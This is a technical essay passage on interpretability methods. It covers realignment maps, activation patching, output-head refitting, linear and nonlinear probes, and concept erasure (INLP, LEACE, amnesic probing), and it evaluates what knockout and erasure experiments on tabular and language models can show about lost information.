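Realignment would be a good test of the ColEmb-2 result. A researcher would fit a map at the ICL input from the row vectors produced without ColEmb-2 to those of the intact model, then run the 12 unchanged ICL blocks on the mapped vectors. If the knockout only changed the frame of the row vectors, a good map might raise the network's accuracy from 0.583 to about 0.80. That estimate takes the retrained probe's score of 0.752 after the knockout and adds the roughly 5 pp by which the intact network outscores a probe at the ICL input.

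The researcher should fit the map on many tables and test it on others. Clean activations contain information about the labels, and late ones contain the network's own prediction, so a map fitted on a single table could learn which of that table's features predict the label and become a classifier itself. Testing on other tables also tests the claim that the knockout puts the ICL blocks' input into a different frame. These blocks use the same weights for every table, so if their input is in one wrong frame, one map should correct it for all tables. If every table needs its own map, "a different frame" is a poor description of what happened.

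As a stricter control, the researcher could fit the map only on tables with random labels. Such a map could learn how the intact model formats its vectors, but not any real relationship between features and labels. If it still restored accuracy on ordinary tables, the case for a change of frame would be much stronger. The researcher should also fit separate maps for context rows and query rows, at least as a check, because only context rows come with labels.

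### Why restoring the whole clean state proves little

Biloš and colleagues ran a different repair experiment, called activation patching. They knocked out block 0 of TabPFNv2, then overwrote the activations at a later point with those from the intact run on the same input. They measured the result as

recovery = (patched accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (intact accuracy − damaged accuracy)

On ten datasets, the knockout lowered accuracy from 0.874 to 0.443. Patching at block 0, 5 or 9 restored it to 0.874, a recovery of 1.00.

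Patching in the whole state from the intact run was bound to restore the output, because the remaining blocks always compute the same output from the same activations. It would have worked even if the knockout had set every activation to zero, since the patch replaces whatever survived with activations from the intact run. Patching therefore cannot distinguish lost information from information that survives but that the remaining blocks cannot read. A realignment map can help because, once fitted, it receives only the altered activations.

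For TabICLv2, the same table lists a recovery of 1.00 after a "block-0" knockout that did not lower accuracy. Accuracy was 0.892 with the knockout and 0.891 without it, so the 1.00 comes from dividing −0.001 by itself.

The one failed recovery is more informative. When Biloš and colleagues shuffled the context labels of TabICLv2, restoring the clean activations at ColEmb-2 raised accuracy only from 0.502 to 0.538, compared with 0.891 for the intact run. A simpler explanation than theirs is that labels enter the model again just before the ICL blocks. Those labels were still shuffled, so the patch did not restore everything the downstream network received. Biloš and colleagues instead see the result as a sign that ColEmb-2 is the compression bottleneck. A full recovery does at least show that no damaging input bypasses the patched point, so patching is a useful check of the experimental code.

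A researcher could learn more by patching only part of the state, such as the average vector or the component along the clean probe's direction. If restoring the average alone repaired the network, the missing part would be a constant.

### Refitting only the output head

Another way to test for unreadable information is to refit only the last layer of the network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) does this for federated learning, in which several clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server repeatedly averages the weights. The averaged model often does badly when each client has examples of only a few classes.

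The experiments use small image classifiers, not transformers, and the damage comes from averaging weights instead of a knockout. But the question is the same: did the averaged model lose the features it needed, or does its output head fail to use them? These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes:

| Clients' data | Original head | Head refitted on 200 images | New linear probe, full training set |
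|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 68.3% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Severely skewed | 43.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |

The output head and the probe are both linear classifiers on the same activations, so they can be compared directly. The result is strong evidence that the original head was failing to use features that were still available.

Refitting the head leaves a 15-point gap, which the paper attributes partly to damage in the earlier layers. Most of the gap probably arises because the head was refitted on only 20 images per class. The probe, which has the same linear form as the head but was trained on much more data, reached 64.7%, only 3.8 points below the probe on the evenly trained model.

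"Misaligned" may also suggest a more complicated failure than the one that occurred. The original head misclassified every cat and every deer, which could happen if its offsets for those two classes were too low, even if all its directions were right. Refitting only the ten offsets would test this.

The paper also supports its account with a realignment map. The evenly trained model's head scored 12.7% on raw features from the skewed model, and 66.3% after a linear map converted them. But there was no reason to expect one model's head to work on another model's raw features. The score after conversion confirms that the skewed model's features contain the class, as the probe had already shown, but it doesn't explain why that model's own head fails. *Ghosted Layers*, by contrast, puts the repaired activations back into the same model.

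A similar comparison helps to locate the failure in TabICLv2. After the ColEmb-2 knockout, a frozen linear probe after the last ICL block scores 0.704, 12 pp more than the network itself (0.583). The network's output head receives the same activations as the probe, which suggests that much of the failure occurs in the head and that the ICL blocks still produce vectors that separate the classes fairly well. The probe has an advantage, though, because it was fitted separately for each table, while the head uses the same weights for all of them. Refitting the head across many tables, with the ICL blocks unchanged, would show how much of the 12 pp it could recover.

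## What it takes to show that information is lost

If a refitted probe or a realignment map succeeds after a knockout, the altered activations must still contain the information needed for the prediction. Failure is much harder to interpret. A retrained probe did no better than the majority baseline after block 0 of TabPFNv2 was knocked out, but that result alone cannot show that the class information was lost.

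### What a failed retrained probe leaves open

A retrained linear probe can fail for several reasons even though the label is still in the network:

| Possibility | Test | What another failure would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The label has a nonlinear form | Several kinds of nonlinear probe, or a test of statistical independence | Forms that none of these can detect |
| The label is at another position, or later blocks can rebuild it | Probes at other positions and later layers | Labels spread across many positions |
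| The label has a linear form that the probe failed to learn | More fitting rows, and a planted signal of known strength | Signals weaker than the planted one |

When researchers remove a label by linear methods, it often survives in nonlinear form. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed gender from a set of word vectors with a method explained below. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, did no better than chance, so anyone who had tried only that one would have wrongly concluded that gender was gone.

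A kernel measures the similarity between two vectors and lets an otherwise linear method draw curved boundaries. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) erased gender using seven kernels or mixtures of kernels. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel predicted gender with an average accuracy of 59%, but one with different polynomial settings averaged 98%. A network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure.

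Researchers can also test for independence without choosing a classifier. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure called HSIC, which with suitable kernels is zero only if two variables are independent. The estimate from n examples is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the similarity between every pair of activation vectors, L contains the same for the labels, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when examples with similar activations tend to have similar labels. Shuffling the labels many times shows how large the result would be by chance. But as Akbari and colleagues explain, the test assumes that any dependence is fairly smooth, because a complicated enough function can find a pattern in a finite sample even when the activations and labels are independent.

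In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that full nonlinear erasure is possible under ideal conditions, which ordinary training may not reach. Their results on BERT's vectors for short biographies are strong evidence of erasure, but not proof. The method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession about 74% of the time.

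Probes alone cannot prove in general that information is absent. *LEACE* points out that activations could in principle contain a label in encrypted form, which no feasible probe could read. A proof has to show, from the structure of the computation, that the information could not have reached the activations being probed. Zeroing row attention in every block of Mitra comes close to such a proof for the context labels. Each query row's vectors then depend only on that row's own features, apart from any preprocessing shared across the table, so the context labels cannot have reached them. A probe trained on labels supplied by the researcher might still predict the class from the row's features, which remain in the vectors.

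### Information that returns later

Information missing at one layer may reappear at a later one. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the layers after it. The new probes were 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than normal when they removed the information from one of the first seven layers, and 16.6 to 46.4 points less accurate when they removed it from a layer in the second half of the network.

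In those runs, BERT's input included the word in question. When the word was hidden, probes on later layers scored 32.7–42.1% after removal from the second layer, little better than the 31.8% from always guessing the most common tag. So later layers do not always recover the removed information.

When a linear probe recovers the removed information in a later layer, BERT may have converted a surviving nonlinear signal into a linear one, or attention may have copied the information from elsewhere. One possible source is the vectors of BERT's special marker tokens, which Elazar and colleagues left unaltered.

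### Checking that the probe could have succeeded

To rule out a lack of data, a researcher can refit the probe on increasing numbers of rows and see whether accuracy levels off. A more direct check is to plant a signal in the altered vectors. For a two-class label y = ±1, the researcher adds εyv to each vector, where v is a random direction, and finds the smallest ε that the probe can detect. If the probe misses planted signals as strong as the one it found in the clean activations, its failure on the altered ones is very weak evidence that the information is lost.

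A researcher who also fits a method for removing the label should use separate rows to fit that method, train the new probe and run the final test. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a study of edits to language-model activations, splits its 200 rows into groups of 120, 40 and 40 for these steps and rotates them over five rounds. It describes a new probe's failure as reduced "linear accessibility" rather than as an absence of information.

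### Damage without loss

A damaging intervention also does not prove that information was removed. In an example from training, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the other half. Yet for orders of magnitude more training steps, their internal vectors still represented the dropped rules as equivalent to the retained ones. When a dropped rule appeared in the input, the models also used it to predict what came next about as well as possible.

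Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it is not a direct model of a knockout. But it shows that a network can stop displaying knowledge long before losing it.

Jiang found the same mistake in the common practice of deleting a probe's direction to test whether a network relies on a label. For a unit vector w, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Jiang tried this on three tasks in which the right answer changes with each new symbol. In the parity task, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are repeatedly rearranged, which has six possible values. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open, from zero to ten. The main models have four layers and vectors of length 128, and they include a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks. Jiang also fine-tuned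 pretrained models on these tasks, including Pythia-160M, a transformer with 160 million parameters, and Mamba-130M.

The label was still linearly readable after the deletion. In the transformer's first layer on the bracket task, a new probe scored 1.000 both before and after. In the last layer of Mamba on the parity task, its accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. The same held when Jiang deleted every direction that a multiclass probe used. A fall in the network's accuracy, large or small, therefore could not show whether the network needed the label.

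### A label stored twice

In Jiang's earlier example, (y, y) contains two copies of the label. Deleting the first copy breaks a downstream network that uses it, but not one that uses the second. A refitted probe can recover the label from the remaining copy in both cases, so its score doesn't show which copy the network uses.

A noisy version is closer to real activations. Let

x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = y + e₂

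where the labels are equally common and the errors are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 0.1 and 0.2. The best linear probe trusts the cleaner copy twice as much, so its score is 2x₁ + x₂ and its direction is (2, 1). The classes differ along a different direction, (1, 1), because a change of label moves both copies equally. Deleting (2, 1) therefore leaves part of the class difference behind:

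| Operation | Best accuracy of a new linear probe | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.99% | Both copies |
| Delete the first coordinate | 98.7% | The noisier copy |
| Delete the probe's direction, (2, 1) | 85% | A mixture of label and noise |
| Delete the class difference, (1, 1) | 50% | The difference between the errors |

If d is the difference between the two class averages, deleting the probe's direction w leaves a difference of d − (d · w)w. This is zero only if w and d lie along the same line. An accurate probe usually points in a different direction from d because it gives less weight to noisy directions. A refitted probe can therefore recover some information about the label even if the model has no separate backup copy of it.

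### Deleting a direction and knocking out a block

Deleting a direction can destroy information already in the residual stream, whereas skipping a block removes only that block's update, which the researcher did not choose for its content.

If a researcher tries to delete a label and a refitted probe can still recover it, the deletion has failed. The same result after a block knockout doesn't mean the knockout failed, because it was never designed to remove the label.

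Both kinds of experiment need a comparison with an equally large disturbance that does not target the information. For a deleted subspace, the comparison can be deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. For a skipped block, a researcher could keep the block and add a random vector with the same length as the block's usual update. If adding the vector does as much damage as skipping the block, the damage from skipping is weak evidence that the network needed the update's particular content.

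### Iterative nullspace projection

To remove everything a linear probe can use, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020:

1. Fit a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
2. Find its nullspace, the set of vectors on which all its weights give a score of zero.
3. Project the activations onto the nullspace, which deletes every direction the classifier uses.
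4. Fit a new classifier on the projected activations.
5. Repeat until no new classifier beats the majority baseline.

Each classifier can use only directions that the earlier ones did not use. The final projection keeps only the part of each vector that lies in every classifier's nullspace, so it disables all the classifiers.

On the noisy two-copy example, INLP deletes the direction (2, 1), then finds a probe with 85% accuracy and deletes the one remaining direction. The two deletions also remove the difference between the errors, which contained no label information and could have been kept.

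*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting the difference between class averages protected gender about as well in one projection as INLP did in 35. The number of rounds INLP takes therefore doesn't show how many copies of the information are stored.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing uses erasure to study behaviour. Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's final vectors, passed the results to the unchanged output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. These results are for words that BERT could see, and the vectors have 768 entries:

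| Erased property | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

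The part-of-speech result is good evidence that word prediction depends on directions related to that property. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because deleting 738 random directions does nearly as much harm. Phrase starts are easy to decode, yet erasing them did no damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure, although six is a very small sample.

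INLP may also remove properties that correlate with the chosen one. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the output layer the true part of speech as an extra input and trained it further. Word accuracy rose to 97.3%, above its original level. This is consistent with selective erasure, but the extra training may also have repaired unrelated damage.

### Erasure in a single step

*LEACE* avoids the repeated rounds. The converse of its theorem on equal class averages also holds. If no linear rule can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, then the class averages must be equal. An eraser therefore only needs to equalise the averages. Of all the linear maps with an offset that do this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change.

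For two classes, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, m their overall average and d the difference between the class averages. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d · [w · (x − m)] / (w · d), where w = Σ⁻¹d

In the two-copy example, LEACE estimates the label as (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and subtracts this from both coordinates. The result is

((x₁ − x₂)/3, −2(x₁ − x₂)/3)

The label cancels in x₁ − x₂, so only the errors remain. LEACE also preserves the overall average, unlike Jiang's deletion, which sets one component to zero. Removing an average can break a network without removing any information about individual inputs, as shown by the earlier example of a block that adds a constant.

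For a label with K classes, LEACE removes at most K − 1 dimensions. When its developers repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, yet a classifier could still beat the majority baseline on the resulting vectors. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP's layer-by-layer results may therefore have reflected unrelated damage more than the importance of part of speech.

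Erasing a label from one layer does not stop later layers from rebuilding it. *LEACE* therefore also tests "concept scrubbing", which erases the label from the input to every block. The erasers have to be fitted in layer order, because each one changes the activations that the next one receives.

The increase in a model's loss after erasure can depend as much on the erasure method as on the information erased. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. SAL, a similar method without an offset or a correction for correlated features, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency. Since both methods target the same linear information, the extra 1.51 bits under SAL probably come from unintended damage to the model's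 representations.

### Jiang's erasure results

Jiang replaced the single-direction deletion with INLP, applied at the first layer where the label was easy to read. The damage is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost:

relative loss = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

A parity model that starts at 100% would therefore fall to 64.5% with a relative loss of 0.71. These are the averages for the pretrained models, with standard deviations over four training seeds:

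| Model and task | New probe after erasure | Chance | Relative loss | Loss from a random subspace of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.538 | 0.50 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.635 | 0.50 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.420 | 0.09 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.492 | 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

On parity, erasure did far more damage than random deletion. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on the readable label and that the single-direction test wrongly made it look unimportant. The main text gives losses of at most 4.9% from single-direction deletion on parity and permutations in the small models, but an appendix reports average losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast with erasure may be smaller than it appears.

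The erasure was also incomplete. Jiang allowed up to 256 of the 768 directions to be removed, but only 4 of the 16 combinations of model, task and seed reached chance. Jiang suggests that wide networks store the label more redundantly, but INLP's inefficiency could also explain this. LEACE would need to remove only one dimension for parity and at most ten for bracket depth. Randomly deleting so few dimensions would also do less harm, which would make the bracket results easier to interpret.

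A random subspace of equal size is also an imperfect control, because it may account for much less of the variation in the activations than the INLP directions do. Jiang matched variance for single directions but not for whole subspaces.

The choice of layer further weakens the parity result. The probe's label is also the answer the network must output, and Jiang erased it in the last three layers of Pythia or the last two of Mamba. Most of the parity and permutation tests on the small models took place after the final layer, where only a normalisation step and the output head remain. Removing an answer just before the output will almost certainly harm performance, and reveals little about how the network computed that answer.

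The bracket result for the small transformer is more informative because Jiang erased depth after the first of four layers. Deleting 32 INLP directions caused a relative loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

One of the small recurrent networks lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy on parity after Jiang deleted 100 of its 128 directions. A new probe still scored 0.859 on average, so much of the answer was still linearly readable, and the loss of the label cannot by itself explain the network's failure.

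The opposite happened with one seed of the small Mamba model on parity. After INLP deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, close to chance, but the network lost no accuracy. Jiang presents this as a case where the model solves the task even though the label is linearly undecodable. But the erasure was applied after the last layer. If the output head is linear, as is usual, it is almost a linear probe, and it still gave the right answers. The normalisation step may have made a nonlinear signal readable to the head, or the new probe may have failed to find a linear rule that the head already had. Scoring the head's weights as a frozen probe, with and without normalisation, would help distinguish these explanations.

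Jiang tried a nonlinear probe, which beat the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points at the main layers. But the linear probe was already at least 99% accurate there because the activations were intact, so the test cannot show whether the label survived erasure in a nonlinear form.

### Decodable, used and necessary

Information is decodable at some point in a network if a specified kind of probe can recover it there. The network uses the information if changing it there would change the output through later computation. The information is necessary if the task cannot be done without it.

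Phrase starts can be decoded from BERT's final vectors, but they are apparently neither used nor needed for word prediction at that point. They may still matter earlier in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, erasing phrase starts from layers 5 and 7 harmed prediction somewhat.

A model can use information that is neither linearly decodable nor necessary. Suppose a later MLP reads a hint from the product of two coordinates. A linear probe cannot recover the hint, but changing the hint changes the output. If a backup head supplies the same hint whenever those coordinates are zero, erasing them does not hurt performance.

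In the parity task, information can be necessary but neither decodable nor used. Every digit is necessary because flipping any one of them changes the answer. If a network discards the first digit at the input, no probe can recover that digit from later activations, and the network cannot use it, so its accuracy on random strings will be no better than chance. Here "necessary" means necessary for the task, since a network cannot depend on information it does not use.
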